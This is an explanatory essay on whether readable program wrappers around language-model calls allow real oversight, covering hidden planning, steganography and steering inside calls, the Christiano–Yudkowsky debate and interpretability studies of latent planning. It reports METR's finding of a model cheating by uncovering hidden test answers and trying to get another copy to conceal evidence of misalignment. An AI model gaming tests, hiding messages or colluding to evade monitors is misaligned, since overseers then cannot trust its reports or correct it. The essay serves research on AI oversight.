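# Hidden reasoning inside model calls: does a readable symbolic wrapper give oversight?

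## What a symbolic wrapper records and what it leaves out

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. In many products that rely on one, programmers write an ordinary program, in a language such as Python, that works through the job and uses the model only for certain steps, such as classifying a message or choosing between options. This program is called a *symbolic wrapper* because it consists of explicit instructions that a person can read, unlike the billions of numbers inside the network. A *call* is a request from the wrapper to the model, including everything the model computes before it returns an output. The *interface* is the agreed form of what goes in and what comes back, such as a number, a choice from a list, or free text. For each run, the wrapper stores a *record* of its own steps and the inputs and outputs of every call.

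The people responsible for such a system can read the program before it runs and the record afterwards. For this to count as oversight, they must be able to tell what the system is doing and why in time to correct it. That depends on how much of the decision-making happens inside the model calls.

### Kinds of wrapper

Wrappers are common and go by several names. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, uses the term "scaffolding" and defines a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine, a helper that a larger program runs when needed. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support system with separate prompts for routing a query, answering it from retrieved documents, selecting a tool, reviewing the answer for safety and summarising. The software runs these prompts as a graph with branches and retries.

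The simplest kind of wrapper is a fixed program that calls a model for single steps. *Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) describes this design. The program, not the model, keeps track of the state of the task. It parses each output, uses loops and conditions to choose the next step, and builds a prompt that contains only what that step needs. The paper's example answers yes-or-no questions from a large collection of paragraphs. The program ranks the paragraphs by the probability the model assigns to the question given each one, and keeps the top few. It then builds a chain of reasoning step by step, with a different paragraph in the prompt each time. When the question was whether members of the band The Police could perform lawful arrests, the model gave the members' names, then the fact that they are not police officers, and then the conclusion that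 they could not, each in a separate call. With the model OPT-175B, this program reached 66.4% accuracy, compared with 60.1% when the same model reasoned in one go.

A fixed program differs from an agent. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code paths direct the model, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. An agent also has a wrapper, but it is typically a very small loop that passes tool results back to the model until the model stops. Someone who reads that loop learns almost nothing about what the agent will do.

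In another kind of wrapper, the program is a search or planning algorithm and the model proposes or scores its options. Tree of Thoughts, the best-known example, keeps a tree of partial solutions. In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon (2026) explains that a search component decides which branch to extend, while the model, which keeps no memory between calls, suggests next steps and may estimate how promising each partial solution is. Code can then keep a set number of the best-scoring states at each level or drop branches that score badly, according to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026). Sharon says the search code has full control of the strategy, but that strategy depends on scores produced by model calls. A stricter arrangement, LLM+P, uses the model only to translate a problem into a formal planning language. A classical planner then solves the translated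 problem, whether or not it matches the original.

The last kind splits a question into sub-questions for separate calls. Ought, a research organisation that studied how machines could support human reasoning, calls the underlying idea *factored cognition*, which means reducing a long task to short tasks that each make sense on their own. Its example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. One step clarifies the question and another finds papers. Further steps check whether each paper studied a similar population, reports a randomised trial, and has a tolerable risk of bias. A final step synthesises the remaining studies.

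Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built such a wrapper in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. One model call breaks a question into sub-questions, fresh calls answer them without seeing the original question, and a last call combines the answers. Anyone can read the program, but the model writes the sub-questions, so the plan the program follows is itself the output of a call. The researchers acknowledge that the last call can also ignore sub-answers that do not fit the model's biases.

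### Tokens, forward passes and written reasoning

A model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_1$ to $y_{t-1}$, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, $p(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$. A sampling rule picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Each run of the network is called a *forward pass*. A page of prose takes hundreds of forward passes, while a score such as 88 on its own takes one or a few.

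Within a pass, information moves through the network's layers in one direction. In the standard architecture, the Transformer, a result from the late layers can get back to the early layers only as a token. This is why models do better on hard problems when they write out partial results before answering. This intermediate text is called *written reasoning*, or chain of thought. What an overseer can learn from it depends on what happens to it next.

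Even if the wrapper stores all of the model's written reasoning, that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this by inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning and counting how often the final answer changed. It changed 9.6% of the time with ordinary chain of thought and 33.6% of the time with factored decomposition. When the answer stayed the same, it may have rested on something outside the written reasoning, or the model may have noticed the mistake and worked around it without writing that down.

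The model often writes reasoning that the wrapper discards. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed program that solves the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes a little over a million moves. Each model call supplies one move. The code passes on only the move and the resulting position from each response. If a response runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, the code discards it and calls the model again.

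This worked as a reliability rule, since the run finished without an error. But the discarded text was informative. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. The researchers let the early rounds run longer to check this. A company that provides a model can create the same gap by keeping the reasoning on its own servers and returning only the answer. In both cases, the text existed and someone could have kept it.

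Better record-keeping cannot recover computation that never becomes text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to bound such computation. They define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no step a person can read. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper limit of 11,662 basic operations in sequence within a single forward pass. This figure measures only the length of the chain, and leaves out the enormous amount of work the network does in parallel at each point along it.

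Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, extend the measure to whole systems and find that text passed between steps or agents adds no opaque depth. If a wrapper chains a thousand calls and only text passes between them, the longest unreadable stretch is still one forward pass. The stretch is longer in models that do *latent reasoning*, which feed their internal numbers back into the network in place of tokens. Their opaque depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of latent steps. Memories stored as internal numbers have a similar effect, because an unreadable chain can then continue from one call into the next.

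Low opaque depth does not guarantee that the reasoning is readable or that a record of it exists. Sheffield and colleagues count text as a readable break based on how the developers trained the model, even if later training turns the reasoning into gibberish. The measure also doesn't depend on whether anyone kept the text, so a wrapper that deletes all written reasoning has the same opaque depth as one that saves all of it.

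### A purchasing program and its record

In an invented example, a firm needs 200 office chairs for at most €40,000, delivered within 21 days. Its purchasing program gives a first model call the request and the firm's supplier directory, and asks for up to 8 suitable suppliers. A second call receives the directory entries for those suppliers and scores each with a whole number from 0 to 100. Ordinary code sorts the scores and keeps the top three suppliers. A third call picks one and fills in a formal purchase plan, with fields for supplier, quantity, total price and delivery time, and a one-sentence justification.

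A *checker* then compares the plan with the budget and the delivery limit. A checker is ordinary code that tests an output against stated rules without relying on the model that produced it. If the plan passes, code places the order. No model call can place an order itself or alter the program. The wrapper stores the requested answers and drops any reasoning that arrives with them.

One run leaves this record:

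| Line | What the record holds | What it does not contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | 200 chairs, at most €40,000, within 21 days | Nothing relevant; a person typed it |
| 2. First call | In: request and directory. Out: suppliers A, B, C, D, E, F, G | Which firms the model considered and left out; why it stopped at seven |
| 3. Second call | In: seven directory entries. Out: A 71, B 88, C 64, D 90, E 79, F 83, G 58 | What counted towards each score, and how heavily |
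| 4. Code | Sort the scores; keep D, B and F | Nothing; anyone can redo the sort |
| 5. Third call | In: entries and scores for D, B and F. Out: supplier B, 200 chairs, €37,000, 14 days, "Reliable delivery at a fair price" | How the model compared the three; why B beat the higher-scoring D; whether the sentence played any part in the choice |
| 6. Checker | 37,000 is within 40,000: pass. 14 is within 21: pass | Whether another supplier would have served the firm better |
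| 7. Code | Order sent to supplier B | Nothing relevant |

An auditor could redo lines 4 and 6 by hand, but nearly all the judgement happens in the model calls in lines 2, 3 and 5. Repeating those calls would help only a little, because sampling makes their output vary. Sharon lists this among the peculiarities of this kind of search, noting that the same starting point yields different continuations each time. A second run might return a different list of suppliers. If it returned the same list, the auditor would know that the choice was stable but not what it was based on.

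Everything in this run may be in order, but the same seven lines are also consistent with three things the firm would want to know about.

- *Hidden planning*: the second call could set its scores according to which three suppliers it expects to survive the sort, through reasoning that does not appear in the record.
- *Hidden messages*, or *steganography*: the justification on line 5 could pass for ordinary business prose while carrying information for a reader who knows how to find it.
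- *Steering*: answers that all respect the interface could bring about an order to B, while the program runs exactly as its programmers wrote it.

Steering requires neither a plan nor a message. A bias towards B in the second call's scores would be enough.

### A readable program and a readable computation

Reading the program reveals only part of what the system did. The purchasing program's rule "keep the three highest scores" fully explains why supplier E dropped out with a score of 79, but not why E scored 79. Schlag and colleagues recommend wrappers partly because splitting a problem into steps can make a system easier to interpret, but they say in the same passage that the computation inside a large Transformer is notoriously hard to interpret. Storing more intermediate text explains more of what happened, but not all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable intermediate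 step is a snapshot of part of the computation's state, which falls well short of an explanation of the algorithm.

The label "score" on line 3 can also mislead, because a programmer chose the word and the number under it may not measure what it suggests. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that looks like a model of the world on a diagram. Because training tuned all of MuZero's components together for reward, that component need not represent the world in any way a person could follow. If the firm trained the purchasing program's calls jointly on business results, the meaning of the program's numbers could drift in the same way without any change to the diagram.

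How much this matters depends on the task, and the number of calls is a poor guide to it. In the Towers of Hanoi run, every prompt stated the strategy and each position had one correct next move, so a reader can check any output in the record without knowing how the model arrived at it. The purchase has only one scoring call, but that call leaves more unexplained than the million calls in the puzzle, because supplier B has no correct score to compare it with.

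## The argument that a readable wrapper gives oversight

The case for wrappers rests less on checking each output than on how the system is put together. Its defenders do not usually lay it out step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. Each call has a task that a person understands.
2. Calls exchange information in forms that a person understands.
3. Each call does its task and nothing else.
4. If every step is acceptable, the whole is acceptable, or its fault is visible in the record.

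If all four conditions hold, reading the record is oversight. The purchasing program seems to meet the first two easily. "Score these suppliers from 0 to 100" is a simple task to understand, and the calls pass along names, whole numbers and a short form. The other two are harder to establish, because they concern what happens inside a call and what the steps do together.

### Supervising steps instead of results

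In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought set out the case as a choice between two ways of supervising a machine-learning system. With *outcome-based* supervision, developers measure the final result and adjust the whole system to improve it. With *process-based* supervision, they divide the work into steps that people understand and supervise those steps directly. Similarly, engineers had reason to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it unfolded in space because they understood the deployment plan and the modules, without needing a track record of similar telescopes.

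One of Ought's examples, an adviser for business decisions, resembles the purchasing program. Developers could train it on business returns, so that it learns to recommend whatever makes money. Or they could train it to imitate choices that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known, and give the supervisor AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly. A mixed version would imitate people's choices but use predicted returns to decide between options that look equally good.

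Ought gives two reasons to supervise the process rather than outcomes. First, outcome data for long-range forecasts and policy decisions arrive too late or never, so developers have little to train on. Second, a capable system trained on a measure will eventually raise it by the easiest route, which may be to tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institutions that produce it.

This argument holds only if somebody understands the role of each component and has grounds for believing that the component fills it. Ought also wants to limit the system's hidden computation and unreadable memory, so that less of what the model has learned can stay hidden. The designers therefore have to ensure premise 3, that a call does its task and nothing else, because a readable program does not guarantee it.

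The term "process-based supervision" also covers a different proposal, now known as MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). A reviewer judges each proposed step before anyone carries it out, and training never uses what happens afterwards. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for seizing money or influence that would help it later. But the model may think for hours before it proposes a step, without anyone reading its reasoning. MONA removes one incentive for bad behaviour, but it doesn't make the record more informative.

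### More wrapper, weaker model

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Ought credits with much of its thinking, argued in 2023 that language-model agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI if people understood both the tasks their parts solve and the interfaces that connect them. Such an agent pursues its goal through steps that a person would rate highly, so what the model has learned about human approval guides every step. Developers don't need to give the system a measurable target that it could game, and dividing the work gives people more places to inspect it and intervene.

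Christiano's main claim was that, at the same level of capability, a weaker model inside a more elaborate wrapper is safer than a large model that does nearly everything itself. One danger he had in mind was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. He tied that danger to the complexity of the model that training optimises as a single piece. People design the wrapper's interfaces, so these are not a product of that optimisation.

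Suppose a single large model could read the request for 200 chairs, place the order, and buy exactly as well as the three-call program does with a smaller model. In the program, anyone can read the sort, the cut to three suppliers and the budget check, which replace some of the work the large model would do internally. The smaller model is also less able to do anything elaborate in the part that nobody can read.

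This argument holds capability fixed, so it doesn't show that adding a wrapper to a given model makes it safer, because a better wrapper usually makes the whole system more capable. Christiano recognised this problem. He expected progress on agents to draw in investment and leave less time to prepare, and he called his view that such progress was good on balance a tentative guess. The main objections concern two kinds of system that he excluded from the argument: those that developers optimise end to end, and those whose model calls are only small parts of a larger computation.

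The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents are a particularly safe route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. This is partly because such an agent can hold its goals and plans in ordinary language, which people can read and change. That works if the agent's goals come from the text. But if training has already given the model an aim of its own, the model may have a reason to misstate its plans, so the text may not be reliable evidence of them.

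### Whether a call does only its task

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in 2018 against an earlier scheme of Christiano's. In that scheme, many copies of a modest AI work on parts of a problem, and developers then train a new AI to imitate the group's combined output. Yudkowsky called the difficulty the *X-and-only-X* problem. Developers can test for a property X and train a system until it has X, but they want a system optimised only for X, and they have no simple test for that.

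His example was an AI that writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Developers can run the program, confirm that it solves cubes and count its moves. The program might also use the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals, and testing it on more cubes would not reveal this. Someone who suspected radio signals could look for them. But there is no end to the extra things a program might do, and a team that skips the search will finish sooner.

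For the scoring call in the purchasing program, X is giving each supplier a whole number from 0 to 100, in an order that looks sensible to a buyer. An unwanted extra, Y, would be keeping supplier B in the top three. The recorded scores fit X whether or not the call also does Y.

Yudkowsky allowed that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because it would have that person's properties and no others. This exception is relevant to language models because they begin as imitators of human text, a fact that Christiano's optimism in 2023 relied on. But Yudkowsky doubted that a near-imitation would be as safe. If the standard is that people can't tell the copy from a human, the copy may have any extra property that people can't detect. Imitating someone exactly is also harder than doing their job well. For example, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator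 but would need pencil and paper to imitate one.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he did not rely on it. In his slightly different description of the problem, training that optimises only for X can produce a model that itself optimises for Y, so that the model's actions serve both. He proposed that a more capable overseer judge each action with some insight into the weaker model's thinking, for instance by sharing its internal weights. Developers would also look for situations in which the model would behave badly, or for proof that it would not, or would study its internals closely enough to see why it would not. He considered both parts of this proposal hard, and said that if either turned out to be impossible he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

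Both parts involve much more than reading steps and their outputs. The most prominent defender of wrappers thus had a separate research programme for premise 3. In 2023 he argued that wrappers lower the risk, not that the record alone can establish this premise.

### Whether acceptable steps add up to an acceptable whole

Yudkowsky argued that the system could still go wrong even if every call did its task and nothing else. He imagined copies of an agent that each run for a single day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how a chain of these agents could invent *Hessian-free optimisation*, a method for training neural networks, unless they were merely operating the parts of a larger intelligence that none of them understood.

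The method is a good choice of example because its small steps are so ordinary. Training a network means changing its parameters $\theta$ to reduce an error $f(\theta)$. A powerful way to choose the change $d$ is to solve

$$H d = -g,$$

where $g$ lists the slopes of the error and $H$, the Hessian, is a table of how those slopes change. For a network with a million parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods never write the table out. They only need the product of $H$ with one list of numbers $v$ at a time, and a program can approximate that from two lists of slopes:

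$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

A worker who can subtract and divide can do this last step. They cannot tell from the numbers whether the finished network will read X-rays or forge signatures.

Yudkowsky argued that filling every desk with good people would not help, because even if each worker could refuse to write down a number, none would know when to refuse. He compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in it by following rules. The rules might produce an order for a meal, but the man's own taste in food would have no influence on it.

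Christiano replied that he had never relied on the rule that good parts make a good whole. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He proposed starting with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combining them in a way that adds none, and repeating the process. He accepted that well-meaning agents can jointly carry out a harmful optimisation, which would leave the original problem unsolved. He thought the real disagreement was over how far difficult thinking can be divided up, and he wanted experiments to settle it.

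So premise 4 does not hold as a general rule. Someone has to show, for a particular wrapper, that combining the steps introduces nothing harmful. An auditor is better placed to check this than Yudkowsky's workers, because the auditor sees all the steps together. Suppose the purchasing program's first call favours suppliers with complete directory entries, the second favours fast delivery, and the third favours firms that have handled large orders before. A buyer could defend each preference, but together they ensure that a new local firm never gets an order, although nobody chose that policy. An auditor who read thirty records side by side might well notice the pattern.

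That option becomes less practical as the computation grows. An auditor would already have to know what the algorithm was for to find the fault in a million lines of arithmetic. Some long arguments also reach a false conclusion through steps in which no reader can find a fault.

### Understanding a search and understanding its guide

Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind that beat top professional players. It combines a neural network with a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. In later versions of the program, the search at a position $s$ tries the move $a$ with the highest value of

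$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

$N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has already tried the move, and the sum runs over all moves $b$ from that position. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gives the move before any search. $Q(s,a)$ is the average of the network's estimates of who will win from the positions reached after the move, and $c$ is a constant. The rule is easy to explain: the search returns to moves that have turned out well and also explores promising moves it has rarely tried. But $P$ and $Q$ both depend on the network, and the rule doesn't explain why the network rates a move highly.

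People can still trust the combination to play for a win, Yudkowsky explained, because the rules of Go determine who won and neither the network nor the search can change them. This stays true throughout training, which copies the results of short searches into the network and so makes the next round of search stronger. He contrasted this with an imaginary network that improves its move somewhat by repeatedly revising its internal state. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state after 100 revisions and then run 200 more, but they would have no outside check on whether the later revisions had made its play better or worse.

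Christiano accepted that his method of amplifying an agent could do no better than a person thinking for an unlimited time. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people with enough time to converge on good enough answers.

The purchasing program is closer to the imaginary network than to AlphaGo. Its checker enforces the budget and the delivery limit, but no rule determines which supplier was the right one. Tree of Thoughts, which can let the model score its own partial solutions, has the same weakness on any task without an outside test. When a task has such a test, there is much less need to understand the network's judgement.

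### Safety scores inside a wrapper

Developers usually test a model's safety by sending it questions directly, with no wrapper. If acceptable parts reliably made an acceptable whole, the results should still hold when the model runs inside a wrapper. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a preprint, tested this on six leading models from early 2026, using four benchmarks that covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three wrappers. One let the model use simple tools in a loop, and another had a critic review the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, divided each question among separate calls, much like Radhakrishnan and colleagues' wrapper.

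Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9% were safe when the models answered directly. The tool loop and the critic barely changed this rate (75.1% and 75.0%), but it fell to 68.6% under map-reduce. The effects also varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

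Map-reduce is the wrapper closest to Ought's ideal of small, separate tasks, but some of its fall in safety scores may be an artefact of measurement. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options before passing work to the other calls. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could by itself move safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. In a small comparison on 50 bias questions with the model DeepSeek V3.2, a standard map-reduce tool that kept the original question lost 4 points, while Gringras's version lost 28.

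The content of the models' sub-questions may also matter. When the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% otherwise. This is only a correlation, from an analysis that Gringras had not planned in advance.

The study has other limits. Gringras tested simple home-made wrappers and could not separate the effect of their structure from that of their prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested. Excluding its results reduces the drop under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6. The benchmarks also don't measure deliberate concealment.

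The results also do not bear directly on Christiano's claim, which compares a weak model in a wrapper with a strong model alone when both setups are equally capable. Gringras compared each model with itself, in and out of a wrapper. The study supports the narrower point that safety scores for a bare model are poor evidence about the same model inside a wrapper that divides up the question.

### Training that moves the planning inside

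Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, objected in 2023 to the premises that look safest, those about understandable tasks and exchanges. He expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated, game-like environments, rewarding them for completing the whole job. Planning would then move into the model, and the code it wrote for sub-problems would become harder to read. He thought ordinary training on human ratings already pushed in this direction by favouring short answers, and that it also left models with a mixture of aims, including flattery, that was hard to describe as one understandable task.

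Habryka doubted that dividing up tasks even improved results. He knew of no natural task on which handing sub-problems to separate processes beat a well-written prompt. Another participant pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its developers removed parts of its wrapper one at a time and found that the parts mattered to its performance. Habryka agreed this was a good example, but still expected end-to-end training to win out.

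Christiano answered that models do much better when they write sentence by sentence, as a person would, and that they had learned this by copying human reasoning. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap answers, its written reasoning and its use of tools would keep growing. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference. He also revised his text to make clear that he was defending better wrappers rather than better ways of training agents end to end.

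Ought had already conceded part of Habryka's point in a 2022 essay. It acknowledged that developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training it end to end, and that the components then soon lose their separate meanings. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had started with structured systems and later abandoned them. Ought hoped that a process-based system could resist this pressure by having one component reject any change that blurred the role of another, though it admitted that this would be fragile. A reader of the essay asked why the system's operators would keep that rule under strong pressure to optimise for results.

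Later developments partly support both Christiano and Habryka. In late 2024, developers began releasing models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing before answering, often on mathematics and programming problems, where code can check the result. These models far outperform models that answer at once on hard problems, so the gap Christiano offered to bet on widened. But much of the gain came from the kind of training he had expected to matter little. Habryka was right about where training was heading, but only partly right that reasoning would move out of the text. Models still do their longest reasoning in writing, and how much they can plan without it is an empirical question.

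Another of Christiano's 2023 forecasts has held up less well. He thought language agents might reach human-level usefulness before any serious *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the intended task) appeared. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same wrapper (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks the model uncovered information about hidden tests or expected answers.

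The cheating was frequent enough to spoil the measurement. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust. It also did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, so serious reward hacking has appeared while at least one important kind of human work still cannot be fully automated.

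This is evidence against assuming that a model will do only its task. It is weaker evidence about a fixed program, because METR's wrapper is an agent loop, and a call that returns seven scores has far fewer ways to cheat. METR also believes that the wrapper's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR caught the cheating and was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. It credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of the model and with not training against the written reasoning, which would have pressured the model to conceal its intentions. But the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR therefore said it could become more worried if a later model appeared to behave much better, since that model might have learned to evade detection.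 METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot show whether a model has improved or has only become better at avoiding the monitors, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

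## Planning inside a single call

Models predict their answers one token at a time, but they sometimes plan ahead within a call without writing anything down. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have found such planning by looking inside models, so far over short distances and towards goals that the prompt had set. The firm with the purchasing program therefore can't rule out hidden planning just by keeping the model's written reasoning.

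### How planning differs from improvising

Suppose a model has to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". It could write a sensible line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the last word. Or it could settle on "rabbit" first and choose the earlier words to lead up to it. Both methods can produce the same line, so a reader can't tell from the poem which one the model used.

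Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this difference into a test with two criteria:

- *Early representation*: while the model is choosing one token, its internal state already contains a pattern that stands for a token it will write later.
- *Influence on what comes before*: if researchers suppress that pattern, the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token disappears from the answer.

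A model is planning if the same pattern meets both criteria, and improvising if the pattern matters only right before the model writes the token.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a similar pair of conditions and explain why reading a future word in the model's internal state is not enough to show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, an observer could probably predict its later numbers from its internal state, but the task needs no planning. Similarly, a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would still write "is", which fits any capital, so the representation causes the later word without shaping the words that lead up to it.

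Neither criterion covers where the goal came from. In the couplet, the person who wrote the prompt asked for a rhyme. A model would have an aim of its own if it worked towards an outcome nobody had asked for, and did so across many different requests. Planning ability makes such an aim more dangerous, and Nainani and colleagues mention unintended goals as a reason to study planning. But the ability is not evidence of the aim, because a model can also plan towards goals that other people give it.

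### Why a supplier might be missing from the list

In the recorded run of the purchasing program, the first call could name up to eight suppliers and named seven, A to G. Suppose the directory also contains a supplier H, which sells suitable chairs. If the first call had listed H, the second call would have scored it 92. The code would then have kept H, D and B, and the third call might have chosen H over B.

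The omission may involve no foresight. Perhaps the model missed H because its entry says "workspace seating" where the others say "office chairs". The model might also have planned harmlessly, by choosing all seven names before writing the first. That would meet both published criteria, since a pattern for "G" would be present early and would shape the names before it.

The firm should worry about a different case, in which the model leaves out H because of what the code will do next. The published criteria don't quite cover this case, because they concern tokens that the model will write later in the same answer, and the order to supplier B is an event in the program, two model calls later. But they are easy to adapt: while writing the list, the model would have to represent some later result, such as B winning the order, and suppressing that representation would have to put H back on the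 list.

This also suggests how the two kinds of omission differ in principle. If H is missing because of its directory entry, it will stay missing whatever the program does with the list. If H is missing because it would compete with B in the final choice, the list should change once the model has reason to believe that the program will order from every suitable supplier. The second case requires the model to have some information about the later steps, but the prompt in the example asks only for suitable suppliers. The model could guess those steps from the wording, or it could have learned them if developers had trained the calls on the results of the whole program.

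That kind of training could produce the omission without any planning during the call. If lists tended to earn a higher reward when they left out suppliers like H, the model could develop a habit of omitting those suppliers, much as it might develop a habit of using British spelling. The call would then steer the purchase without representing anything about its outcome, and the record would look exactly the same as if the call had planned the omission.

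A call may also plan around the code for a good reason. The model might leave out H because H often delivers late and the scoring call receives only the directory entries, which don't include this. An auditor who proved that the omission depended on the next step would still have to find out whose interests it served.

### Evidence from inside models

To test for planning, researchers break a network's internal activity into *features*, patterns that each tend to become active for one recognisable concept, such as rabbits. They can then weaken or strengthen a feature while the model runs and see how the output changes.

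In 2025 a team at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed to fit. The team also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model wrote lines for 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, often by writing a different sentence that led up to it.

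This meets both criteria, and later studies have used the same kind of couplet to look for planning in other models. But the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it examined. Either the method missed some plans or the model sometimes wrote without planning.

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes. No feature met both criteria. Features that promoted "habit" had an effect only when the model reached the final word, so Gemma apparently improvised the rhyme, even though its line looks as planned as Haiku's.

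They then tested Gemma on 60 short programming problems that it could solve. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the method was inconclusive for the other 36. In one problem, the program had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Just before the model wrote "digits", it already represented "sort", the word it would write next. When the researchers suppressed "sort", the model wrote a different program that didn't sort the digits and failed the tests.

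Because 36 cases were unclear, 13 out of 60 is not a reliable estimate of how often the model plans. In some unclear cases, the future word already appeared in the prompt, so the feature might have been a memory of the prompt rather than a plan. In others, suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense, which would remove almost any word, planned or not. The researchers found no rule that predicted when the model would plan.

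The version of Gemma that had not yet been trained to follow instructions solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On some of the problems it failed, it planned towards the wrong word or towards two incompatible words at once. This suggests that the ability to plan comes from learning to predict text and that later training improves the choice of target. If so, developers could not prevent planning simply by leaving out goal-directed training.

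Hanna and Ameisen studied a simpler kind of planning in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

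When writing verse, the Qwen models planned little further than one word ahead. The larger ones completed more than half of their couplets with a correct rhyme and often identified a rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen found that even these models seldom planned the line around it.

In the most recent of these studies, *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters to find where in the text a plan is located. They first trained a simple classifier to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break. In the largest models of all three families, it predicted the rhyme much better than a classifier that used the state one token later.

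Then they tested whether the models used that information. They replaced the internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme, and counted how often the new line switched to that rhyme. In 13 of the 14 models it almost never did. Those models apparently went back to the last word of the first line whenever they needed the rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, and replacing the state there switched its rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

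The estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs of poems, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also counted changes in the rhyme, not in the words leading up to it, so they did not test whether Gemma-3-27B writes towards its rhyme as Haiku does. Their more general finding is that a classifier can read information inside a model that the model does not use. If a researcher could read the eventual winner's name inside the supplier-listing call, the results from those 13 models show why this alone would not prove that the call had built its list around that name.

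In all these experiments, the target was a few words away and the task itself called for it. None of them shows a model representing what a computer program will do with its answer. They do rule out the simple argument that models can't plan because they predict one token at a time, since at least some models choose a later word first and write towards it.

### Frontier models against classical planners

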